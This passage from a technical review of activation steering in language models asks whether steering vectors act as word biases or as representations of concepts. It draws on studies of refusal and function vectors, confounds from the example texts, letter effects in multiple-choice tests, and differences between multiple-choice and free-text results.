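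$W_{OV}v$ is the same for every prompt apart from its scale, so its effect on the unembedding is also a fixed preference for certain words. The vector therefore has a word bias that appears only after a head has transformed it, and the heads' outputs need not represent a concept of refusal. The head in layer 23 fits the word-bias reading well, since "wouldn", "don" and "isn" are the beginnings of contractions such as "don't", which a refusal might contain. "Prohibition" is less likely to appear in a refusal, so it is a better candidate for something that later layers use as a concept. Deciding whether the copied vectors act as word biases or as concepts would require tracing what the MLPs do with them. In Gemma, half of the 100 most important connections led into MLPs, and Cheng and colleagues did not examine them closely.

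For half of the experiment, the scoring also favours a lexical reading. Replies to harmless requests counted as refusals if they contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a vector that only inserted those phrases would have scored perfectly. The harmful requests provide stronger evidence because a separate safety model classified the replies by whether their content was unsafe.

### Vectors that set a task

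A language model can infer a task from examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", it answers "Rome". A function vector, taken from the model's activations on such prompts, makes the model do the task without examples. Function vectors are a useful test of the lexical explanation because the right answer changes with every question.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that contributed most to tasks taught by examples in the prompt. They worked with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To build a vector for a task, they averaged each head's output over that task's prompts and summed the results. Adding these vectors about a third of the way up the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples.

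The vectors often decoded to plausible answers, such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for capitals and "cards" and "stocks" for plurals, but the English–French vector decoded to nonsense. To test whether the words explained the effect, Todd and colleagues built replacement vectors from the decoded words alone. One replacement matched the probabilities of the top 100 words, and another matched the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

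| Task | Original vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country–capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present–past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular–plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top-100 column is the most informative. A vector with the same leading words as the original barely worked for antonyms, capitalisation and French, so those words cannot account for the original vector's success on these tasks. For capitals, a vector matched in this way recovered much of that success.

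The last column is harder to interpret. If GPT-J's unembedding has full column rank, as Llama 2 7B's does, matching every logit exactly would reproduce the original vector, apart from whatever the final normalisation removes. The 39.6% for antonyms is therefore not evidence that words explain the effect, because the replacement vector may be close to the original. Sharp drops in accuracy may come from a small mismatch between the two vectors or from the replacement having the wrong length.

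*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) extended this work to 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector was the difference between the average activations on prompts with 15 correct examples and on prompts with 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Steering passed if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The lens passed if, at some layer, it ranked the answer's first token in the top ten more than 10% of the time.

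Steering and the lens both passed in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone passed in ten, and the lens alone in three. The gaps could be very large. In the base Llama model, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital in 88% of cases with the best prompt wording, while the lens detected it in at most 5.6%.

Nadaf takes such gaps as evidence that the vectors work through directions the unembedding cannot decode. The lens readings, however, came from the unsteered model, which named the right capital only 8% of the time without examples, so there was little reason to expect the answer in them. When Nadaf repeated the test on the steered model, the lens still recovered the capital in no more than 7.8% of cases. But after the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so "Paris" must rank highly there if the steered model is about to write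 it.

The scoring probably explains part of the discrepancy. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next one. A model about to write "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and could fail the second. The largest gap, 96% against 4.7%, was on a task that asked for a word's first letter, and a single letter can easily appear by chance in a few tokens of text.

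Nadaf's word lists are better evidence. Vectors for plurals, past tenses and Spanish translation worked more than 90% of the time, yet multiplying them by the unembedding gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", with almost no correct answers among the top 50. Directly boosting those fragments cannot explain why the model gives the right plural for many different nouns. The vectors also worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, before most of the network had run.

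Todd and colleagues' readable lists may not contradict this, because their vectors were made differently. They summed the outputs of attention heads, while Nadaf subtracted whole residual streams. This could explain the difference in readability, since Gemma's heads produced readable vectors from an unreadable one, but the models and layers also differed.

### Depth, training objective or task?

Each of these factors has an experiment that comes close to isolating it. Sinii and colleagues varied the layer while keeping the objective, data and model fixed. The last-layer vector acted mostly as a bias towards one word, the penultimate-layer vector also acted through the MLP, and the middle-layer vectors acted in some other way.

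Cheng and colleagues instead kept the layer fixed and compared the difference-of-means vector with two trained ones, on Gemma and Llama. One was trained to raise the probability of example replies, and the other to make one reply more likely than its opposite. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90%. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. At a given layer, then, the objective made little difference to the route, at least for refusal.

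The objective does affect whether a vector works near the output. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors lost most of their effect in late layers, and inferred that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation that needs those layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors to raise the probability of correct answers and tested them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy declined with depth, but the trained vectors still worked in late layers where extracted ones failed. A late layer can evidently use a vector that is already in a suitable form. Yang and colleagues also found that later layers act on an added vector largely linearly. They rotate vectors added early towards the words relevant to the task, mainly through OV circuits, and mostly just rescale vectors added late.

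How well a word bias works seems to depend on the task. A stock opening is often enough to produce a refusal, and a single "To" improved Qwen's mathematics. A fixed bias helps less with turning nouns into plurals, because each noun requires a different word. Todd and colleagues built their six vectors by one method and added them at the same layer of GPT-J, so only the task differed. The replacements built from 100 decoded words reached about 70% of the original vector's accuracy for capitals, but only about a tenth for antonyms. A bias towards a whole class of words, such as city names, may be enough when the model already has a suitable candidate. The contrast between Qwen and Llama shows that the model matters too.

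This evidence suggests that the layer where a steering vector is added has the clearest effect on the route it takes. Much of the effect of a praise vector added at a middle layer therefore probably comes through the indirect path, so a list of the words it promotes would be a poor guide to how it works.

### Why an indirect route does not establish a goal

The indirect path can also end in word promotion. In these experiments, the refusal heads turned an unreadable vector into a fixed push towards certain words, and Yang and colleagues' early vectors ended up raising the logits of task labels. Disruption also takes the indirect path, because the later layers process a random vector just as they process a meaningful one.

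Function vectors carry something like an instruction, such as "give the plural". The praise vector could likewise carry the instruction "praise this essay". Later layers would apply it to each essay, picking out different strengths and raising the marks. The effect would be mostly indirect, and the vector's own word list might be meaningless. What the model represents about the user need not change.

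The two accounts predict different answers to questions that don't call for praise. If steering makes the model represent the user as wanting praise, the model should predict more disappointment when asked how the user would react to a harsh review. An instruction to praise the essay would give it no reason to change that prediction.

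## How do the words of the example texts get into a steering vector?

A difference-of-means vector carries every average difference between its two sets of texts, not only the labelled one. Suppose that each activation is roughly a sum of features, where feature $k$ has strength $f_k(x)$ in text $x$ and points along $d_k$. Averaging and subtracting then gives

$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar f_k^{\,+} - \bar f_k^{\,-}\right) d_k.$$

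A feature cancels out only if its average strength is the same in both sets. Adding more texts reduces the random error but does not reduce systematic differences.

Take 200 essays, and follow each with "Please praise this" in one set and "Please criticise this" in the other. The essays cancel. The user's wish remains, but so does everything that changes along with it:

- the words "praise" and "criticise", which attention carries forward to the last token
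- the length of the message, if the model splits "criticise" into more tokens than "praise"
- the instruction the model is about to follow
- the reply it is preparing, including the opening word and the format (criticism might come as a numbered list)

These features differ in every pair, so no statistical method could separate them using these texts alone. If the directions for the request word and the wish were at right angles, and the word contributed three times as much to the vector, the vector would have a cosine of 0.95 with the word's direction and 0.32 with the wish's. The researcher would still label the vector "the user wants praise". Example texts in which users state their age or job outright have the same problem.

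More natural messages would add other differences between the sets. If one set had statements like "I'm so proud of this!" and the other had questions like "Could you tell me what's wrong with it?", they would also differ in syntax and in whether the user has set a task. Image models show how such differences can affect steering. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an "age" vector computed from text prompts in which the old people were mostly men also changed the gender of the people in the images.

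In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a topic in the example texts for ten concepts and measured how much this harmed steering. Their basic vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average over all concepts. With a natural mix of topics, it scored 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept strength, fluency and instruction-following. When about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the score fell to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

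That repair depended on knowing which topic to remove. Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It discards directions that vary as much in the texts for other concepts as in the texts for the target concept, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed texts. It would probably help less with the praise vector, because praise words are common in praise-seeking texts and rare elsewhere, and the method is designed to keep directions with that pattern.

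### A vector made for a word

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) deliberately built lexical vectors that shift a sentence from one word to another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They contrasted two prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. One prompt gives the clues "money, finance, teller, account", and the other gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues should cancel, and neither list contains the answer.

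GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then cut these to about 130:

1. A word check removed lists that contained either answer, a variant or a near-synonym, and pairs that differed in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checked that the clues fitted and that the two lists matched in style.
3. A probe had to be able to tell the two lists apart from the model's activations.
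4. A final pass removed near-duplicates.

The steering vector was the average difference at the last token. Wang and colleagues added it at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model completed sentences, and GPT-4o scored the shift towards the target word on a scale from 0 to 2. They also recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They compared the steering vector with a cruder one, the target word's input embedding minus the source word's. The table shows averages over 15 target words.

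| Sentence opening suggests | Clue vector: score | Clue vector: perplexity rise | Embedding vector: score | Embedding vector: perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target word ("bank") | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| The source word ("treasury") | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| An unrelated word ("clinic") | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

The middle row is the most informative. With the openings in the first row, the unsteered model already produced the target word most of the time, so steering could change little. In the middle row, the clue vector had a moderate effect, turning "The government moved public reserves to the treasury" into a sentence about a bank, and the text stayed fluent.

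On the usual measures, this deliberately lexical vector looks much like one with a conceptual label. It works from a middle layer, does little damage and leaves unrelated sentences almost unchanged. A plain boost to one word could look just as selective, though Wang and colleagues take that selectivity as a sign of precision. Suppose a vector added 3 to the logit of "bank" everywhere, multiplying the word's odds by about 20. Its probability would rise from 10% to 69% in one context but only from 0.01% to 0.2% in another, where a judge would see no change.

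The vectors also worked with source words that were not used to build them. The average of the vectors for five source words, such as "treasury" and "lender", scored 0.79 on sentences suggesting those five words and 0.59 on sentences suggesting a related word left out of the average, such as "vault". Success in a new context is therefore weak evidence against the lexical explanation when the vector still pushes towards the same output word.

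Wang and colleagues then used clue lists to steer behaviour. For refusal, one list included "sorry, cannot, decline, harm" and the other "sure, yes, help, assist". For honesty as opposed to sycophancy, the lists included "actually, wrong, mistaken" and "agree, absolutely, brilliant". They compared the results with those from vectors built by Panickssery and colleagues' method. Scores again run from 0 to 2, and a high score in the last two rows means the model refused or disagreed when it should not have.

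| Prompts | No steering | Standard vector | Clue vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (refusal) | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| False claims by the user (honesty) | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Harmless requests (refusal) | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Reasonable opinions (disagreement) | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The clue vectors did better than the standard vectors on every row. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the standard vectors came from multiple-choice questions and the test used free text. Wang and colleagues also call the behavioural results preliminary. Still, a vector can deserve the label "refusal" or "honesty" even if it was made without any examples of a model refusing or being honest.

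Those labels may still be right despite this result. A list such as "sorry, cannot, decline" may evoke the concept of refusal, which later layers use. The steered model also declined in whole sentences rather than just writing "refusal", the answer to the guessing game. But a push towards stock words such as "sorry" and "cannot" could produce much of the same behaviour.

A steering vector that changes the meaning a model represents should also change related predictions. When a sentence described an ambulance taking a crash victim to the nearest building, the "clinic" vector replaced "hospital" with "clinic". If the vector did this by making the model represent the injury as minor, the model should also predict a shorter recovery, even in a sentence that mentions neither a clinic nor a hospital.

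### One label, several parts

Vectors with broad labels can contain unintended word preferences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* decomposes a difference-of-means vector built from answers to biomedical research questions (the PubMedQA dataset) and answers to general instructions (Alpaca). A researcher might reasonably label this vector "medicine".

The researchers matched each token's activation in the biomedical set with a similar activation in the general set and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that rebuilds each input as a sum of a few learned directions, in this case about four out of 16 for a typical input. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with each direction, asked a language model to describe the effect, and kept the directions whose effects were relevant, distinct and consistent with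 their descriptions.

At layer 23 of Llama, four directions survived. One added clinical treatment terms, one added immunology terms, one added references to research, and one made the model use the word "patients" often. A second run with a different random seed also produced a direction for references to patients. At layer 13 of Qwen, one direction made the model present whatever the user asked about as a medical condition, which is closer to a concept. The surviving directions are present in the original vector as well as in the texts. When the researchers passed the difference-of-means vector through the autoencoder, every surviving direction was active, and the rebuilt vector had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original.

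The researchers compared the parts with the whole by steering replies to 128 general instructions and having a language model name the main concept that steering added to each reply. They then measured how similar the named concepts were. The undivided medical vector scored 0.14 to 0.21 across the two models and two layers, while the parts averaged 0.33 to 0.46. With the undivided vector, one reply might bring in mouse experiments and another the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Filtering explains some of this difference, since randomly chosen differences that passed the same filter scored 0.19 to 0.39.

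A vector's effect can also be narrower than its label suggests. The researchers built another vector from unsafe replies minus safe ones, and at layer 13 of Qwen it mainly produced talk of cyberattacks.

The list of parts isn't definitive. Language models wrote and scored the descriptions, with no human labels to check against. The number of parts also depends on the size of the autoencoder. For the unsafe vector, an autoencoder with 16 directions gave seven usable parts, and one with 128 gave 33.

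### One label, several directions

If the label fixed the vector, changing the format of the example prompts should make little difference to the vector's direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), tested seven formats on 36 sets of questions about behaviours and opinions. The formats were different combinations of an instruction to show the behaviour or its opposite, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. Braun built a vector from 250 examples for each pairing of format and question set, and tested all the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat with the same style of question.

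Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so the least similar pair was almost orthogonal. Yet no format steered consistently better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the rest, and for many pairs of formats the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8.

Braun concludes that the formats give different linear approximations of one nonlinear representation, and that how well a behaviour can be steered depends mainly on that representation. Alternatively, the vectors may share a small component that produces most of the steering effect, while the rest of each vector reflects the format. If two vectors of equal length share one component and are otherwise unrelated, a cosine of 0.07 means the shared part is about 26% as long as each vector ($\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$).

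The results for single questions are some evidence against a simple shared component. The correlations between formats were mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors with the same label often helped on different questions. Depending on the format, steering moved 29% to 43% of test questions in the wrong direction.

Either way, successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the only direction that fits its label. A praise vector built from explicit requests and one built from worked examples might both make replies warmer but otherwise have little in common. A researcher who tested only one could mistake a feature of its format for the model's representation of the user's wish. The thesis covers one model and one method, so the range of cosines may differ for others.

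### What careful construction can remove

The simplest precaution is to put the same material in both sets. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that contrasting matched alternatives for the same input reduces contamination from content. The researcher can also end every message with the same sentence and read the activations there, as Kwon did in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) for users who wanted recognition or criticism. This removes differences in the final token and the punctuation around it.

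Even when the example texts share an ending, attention can carry information about their earlier words into it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is, or whether it would steer the model. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that middle layers may stay sensitive to surface words even where a linear probe is worse at identifying them.

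Averaging over many wordings dilutes the contribution of each. If eight wordings contribute equal and unrelated components, averaging shrinks that part of the vector to about 35% ($1/\sqrt{8}$) of its length with a single wording, while whatever the wordings share stays at full size. The shared part may still be something other than the wish, such as tone, because requests for praise tend to be warm and requests for criticism blunt, however many ways the researcher phrases them.

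Testing a probe or steering vector on wordings that weren't used to build it shows whether a result depends on particular words. For a probe, the researcher trains on seven wordings and tests on the eighth. For steering, the researcher builds vectors from separate groups of wordings and compares their effects. Synonyms limit both tests. The probe's training wordings may not include "applaud", but the model's activations for it probably resemble those for "praise". Two vectors built from different wordings may also make the same words more likely in the reply.

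A word-count classifier measures how well the vocabulary alone predicts the label. It uses only the text, turns each message into a list of word counts (usually scaling down the counts of common words), and learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also tests word pairs, short character sequences, and length alone, which can catch differences that single words miss.

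This baseline can change how a result should be read. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. That is 53 points better than a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%), but only 9 points better than word counts alone (54.6%). The margin varies by task. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns detected toxic text and jailbreaks with scores of 0.90 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sentiment they scored 0.83, against 0.97 for a method using activations, because word counts handle phrases like "not bad" poorly.

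A low word-count score can mislead when the test uses new wordings. The classifier has no weight for words missing from its training data, so it may fall to chance even if the new words are close synonyms of the old ones. A probe on the model's input embeddings is a stronger baseline, because related words tend to have similar embeddings. *From Encoding to Generation* includes one, which scored 54.5%. Beating either baseline shows that the activations contain more than the baseline could extract from the words, but not which part of the activations a steering vector uses.

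These precautions all deal with words in the messages, but a vector can also pick up words that appear in neither set. At the end of a message, the model is already predicting the start of its reply, and a user who wants praise makes "Wonderful" a more likely first word. Balancing the messages can't remove that difference, because the user's wish for praise causes it. Ending both messages with the same unrelated question, such as "What is the capital of France?", would help. The first word of the reply should then be the same whatever the user wants, so the reply would contribute less to the difference at the final token.

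## Does a steering vector follow the meaning of an answer or its symbol?

A vector can encode the reply that a model is preparing, and multiple-choice questions make this easy to measure because the reply is a single symbol. Suppose a researcher tests the praise vector by asking the model, "What does this user want? (A) praise, (B) criticism", and steering makes "A" more probable. The vector may have changed what the model represents about the user, or it may favour the letter A. Swapping the options distinguishes these explanations, because a vector that follows the meaning should then favour "B".

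The usual precaution is to balance the answer letters while building the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues did this for 40 sets of questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The answer that showed the behaviour was A in half of the examples and B in the other half, so a preference for either letter should have cancelled out of the average.

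The vectors still worked better with one letter than with the other. The corrigibility vector was more effective when the corrigible answer was B, and a self-awareness vector was more effective when the self-aware answer was A. On yes-or-no questions, it was generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These imbalances explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but very little in others. Balanced examples therefore don't guarantee that a vector's effect is independent of the symbols.

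### Freezing the vector and changing the answer key

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a steering vector's effect comes from the answer's symbol. The test uses NormBank, a collection of social situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. The same behaviour can have different labels depending on the details, so cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected for the chef.

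For each pair of labels, they took up to 2,048 pairs of such situations and asked the model to classify them, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The steering vector was the average difference between the paired prompts' residual streams at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the network. Both prompts in a pair listed the same options, so the letters could enter the vector only through the answer the model was about to give.

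Gao and colleagues then kept the vector and the dose fixed and changed the answer key for new situations. The vector that points from taboo to expected should raise C relative to A under the original key, whether it follows the meaning, the letter or the position on the page. Now suppose the options appear as follows.

| Row | Symbol | Symbol's place in its own sequence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
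| 1 | Z | third | normal |
| 2 | X | first | expected |
| 3 | Y | second | taboo |

The possibilities now make different predictions:

- If the vector follows the semantic label, it raises X, which now means "expected", relative to Y, which means "taboo".
- If it follows the extraction index, it raises Z relative to X. When the researchers built the vector, "expected" had the third symbol and "taboo" the first, and Z and X hold those places in the new sequence.
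- If it follows the row, it raises Y relative to Z, because "expected" was originally in the bottom row and "taboo" in the top one.

In the main test, the researchers kept the letters A, B and C in order and changed only their meanings. The table shows how much steering raised the log-odds of the target over the source, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The figures are averages over four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three pairs of labels.

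| Meaning of A, B, C | Index effect | Semantic effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original key, the effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 100. Under every other key, the vector pushed harder towards the old letter than towards the label it was supposed to represent, and under two of them it pushed slightly away from that label. If tested only with the original key, the vector would have seemed to have powerful control over the model's judgement of social norms.

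Averaging over the six keys gives a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes. Each label is paired with each letter in exactly two keys, so a fixed preference for certain letters cancels out of the average semantic effect, which is 1.02, and a fixed preference for certain labels cancels out of the average index effect, which is 3.60. The two averages add up to 4.62, almost exactly the effect under the original key. The vector therefore seems to carry some information about the labels, but this information accounts for less than a quarter of the apparent effect.

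### Letter, row or list position?

In that test, A was always in the top row, so the index effect could have been a preference for that row. Gao and colleagues therefore ran all 108 combinations of six keys, six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). They dropped combinations in which the unsteered model could not reliably identify what each symbol meant. These figures are not adjusted for random vectors.

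| Model | Semantic effect | Index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the index effect was by far the largest. Qwen's vector instead followed the meaning more than the symbol, although row and symbol also had substantial effects.

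Gao and colleagues caution against taking "index" to mean that the vector represents an abstract idea such as "third option". In every model, the index effect was weaker when other symbols replaced A/B/C. In Gemma it fell from 3.36 with A/B/C to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with digits. An abstract preference for the third option should have survived the change of symbols, so most of Gemma's effect seems to be tied to the specific letters A, B and C. In Qwen, more than half of the effect carried over to X/Y/Z.

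The unsteered models classified only 47% to 51% of the situations correctly, when guessing would give 33%. A model that is unsure might be easier to push towards a letter. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six letter keys, the index effect was still larger than the semantic effect, on average over the models.

The result also holds for Inference-Time Intervention, which adds vectors to selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. In the three models where this method worked under the original key, the index effect ranged from 6.3 to 7.3 under the five other keys, while the semantic effect ranged from −3.1 to 1.7.

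### Where the letter preference enters

Depth makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths, scaled them to equal length and tested them under the five changed keys. They measured the effects as differences in probability instead of log-odds, so the numbers are smaller.

| Depth in the network | Index effect | Index effect minus semantic effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
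| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the network, the vectors followed the meaning of the answer more than its symbol. From 62.5% of the way through, the symbol had the larger effect on average, though Qwen and Gemma switched later than Llama and Mistral.

The token where the researcher reads the activations matters even more. When Gao and colleagues built the vector at the end of the situation's description, before the question and options had appeared, the index effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling this vector to the length of the one built just before the answer didn't restore the effect. Reading the activations earlier removed the letter preference, but the resulting vector didn't follow the meaning either, since the semantic effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007. The model may still represent the norm at that earlier point,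 but in a form that this vector didn't capture or that steering at the answer couldn't use.

Work on unsteered models helps explain the pattern. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to identify the winning option in four-way questions, then reassigned the letters without moving the options. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. In late layers, near the answer, the reverse was true. Models apparently choose an option first and attach a letter to it afterwards. A vector built from late layers, on the token before the answer, is therefore taken after the choice has become a letter.

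Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found something similar in medical questions. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of two Gemma 3 models at the token that produces the answer letter. Features that responded most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct contribution to the letters' logits. The features they identified as medical contributed nothing there, although they were active while the model read the patient's description.

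Gao and colleagues also located the letter preference within the vector. For a sample of prompts, they calculated which small changes to the residual stream would most increase the logit of one letter relative to another. These gradients lay mostly within 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model. They then split the steering vector into the parts inside and outside those dimensions. This resembles projecting a set of words out of the vector, except that the gradients also account for later layers.

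The letter-sensitive part of the vector contained only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the index effect, while the remaining 84.6% kept 1.0%. That remainder had a semantic effect of only 0.006, so removing the letter-sensitive part did not reveal a stronger push towards the right label.

A vector made from the letter gradients alone, with no information about social norms beyond which letters to favour, had an index effect of 0.417, almost twice that of the original vector at the same length. Steering can therefore produce a high score on multiple-choice questions without changing the model's judgement of the situation.

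### Cases where the vector follows the label

Gao and colleagues found the opposite on Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions that people have rated bad, ok or good. The average semantic effect was larger than the index effect under all five changed keys. The semantic effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 in probability, and the index effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.10.

The difference may come from the layer as much as from the task. On Social Chemistry, the researchers steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through the network, and at that depth the NormBank vectors also followed the meaning. They also changed the dose and the prompt, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the reversal.

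A third task, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It used the same layers and dose as NormBank. Averaged over the four models, the index effect was larger under all five changed keys. Llama, Mistral and Gemma each showed this pattern, but Qwen followed the meaning under every key. Qwen also had the highest accuracy without steering, at 61% to 83% depending on the key, so a model that is better at the task may be harder to push towards a letter. Gemma is evidence against this explanation, because it had the strongest preference for the old letters even though it was correct 64% to 67% of the time.

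*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) provides more evidence that steering follows an answer's meaning. The researchers built a vector for judging something correct, using prompts that called for "Yes" or "No", and added it three quarters of the way through the network. One unit of dose raised the logit of the response meaning "correct", relative to the one meaning "incorrect", by 2.39. The effect was 1.30 when the model had to answer with A or B instead, and 0.46 when the two letters swapped meanings. A pure preference for one letter would have made the effect negative after the swap, but it stayed positive.

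The average of the last two figures, 0.88, estimates the push towards "correct", and half the difference between them, 0.42, estimates the push towards a particular letter. At half depth, the same calculation gives 0.55 for the meaning and 0.06 for the letter. At 90% depth, the effect reversed when the letters were swapped, so the letter outweighed the meaning. Depth mattered in a similar way on NormBank. The effect on behaviour was small. Moving the dose from −1 to 1 increased the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points with Yes and No, and by 4.3 and 2.7 points with the letters.

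Gao and colleagues also tried to make a vector that depends less on the letters. They built one under each of the six keys and averaged them, so that any fixed letter preference should cancel. The averaged vector followed the meaning more than the symbol in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and only slightly favoured the symbol in Mistral. Under the original key, the averaged vector had an effect of 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the ordinary vector of the same length. A researcher who tested only that key would have chosen the vector that relied on letters. The test used the same six keys that went into the averaged vector, so it doesn't show how well the method works with a new answer format.

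Showing that a vector follows the label does not establish that it follows the label's meaning. Every answer key contained the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", so a vector could favour whichever option stood beside the word "expected" without representing anything about social norms. Gao and colleagues' results give this worry some support. They built a vector from prompts that contained a label but no situation. When the model answered by writing the label itself, this vector raised the log-likelihood of the target label over the source by 2.62, nearly as much as the 2.85 from the vector built on real situations. It had little effect when the model answered with letters or invented codewords. Having the model answer in words therefore removes the problem with letters but makes it easier for a vector to succeed through words alone. A stricter test would describe each option in words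 absent from the prompts used to build the vector.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

A vector that reliably makes a model choose the intended option may not change what the model writes. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), a corrigibility vector built with Panickssery and colleagues' method made a model choose corrigible answers to multiple-choice questions but did not make its free-text replies more corrigible.

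Gao and colleagues reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors on two Llama 2 chat models and tested them in both formats. Three language models scored the free-text replies from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built new vectors for the same behaviours in four models. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4, but Raj did not check its scores against human ratings. Raj chose each dose for the largest multiple-choice effect that did not lower scores on three general tests by more than about three points.

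| Behaviour | Multiple choice: change in log-odds (Gao) | Free text: change in score out of 10 (Gao) | Free text: score out of 4 with vector subtracted, unsteered, and added (Raj) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 | 2.08, 1.86, 2.08 |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 | 2.25, 2.62, 2.51 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 | 1.35, 2.29, 2.77 |

The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions, but adding it did not increase refusals in free text in either study. Subtracting it lowered free-text refusals somewhat in Raj's models. The sycophancy vector failed on Gao and colleagues' multiple-choice questions but worked in free text in both studies. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in Gao and colleagues' experiment, mostly in the larger of the two models, whereas Raj found the same slight increase whether the vector was added or subtracted.

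A preference for one letter can't explain why the refusal vector failed. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the published questions, the refusal and hallucination vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect. The refusal vector evidently made the model favour the option that described refusing, without making it refuse. A model may use different computations to recognise or prefer a description of a behaviour than to carry it out. The doses in the two formats differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

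How a vector is built probably matters too. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors did increase refusals in free text, but they were built from harmful and harmless requests, whereas Panickssery and colleagues built theirs from multiple-choice answers.

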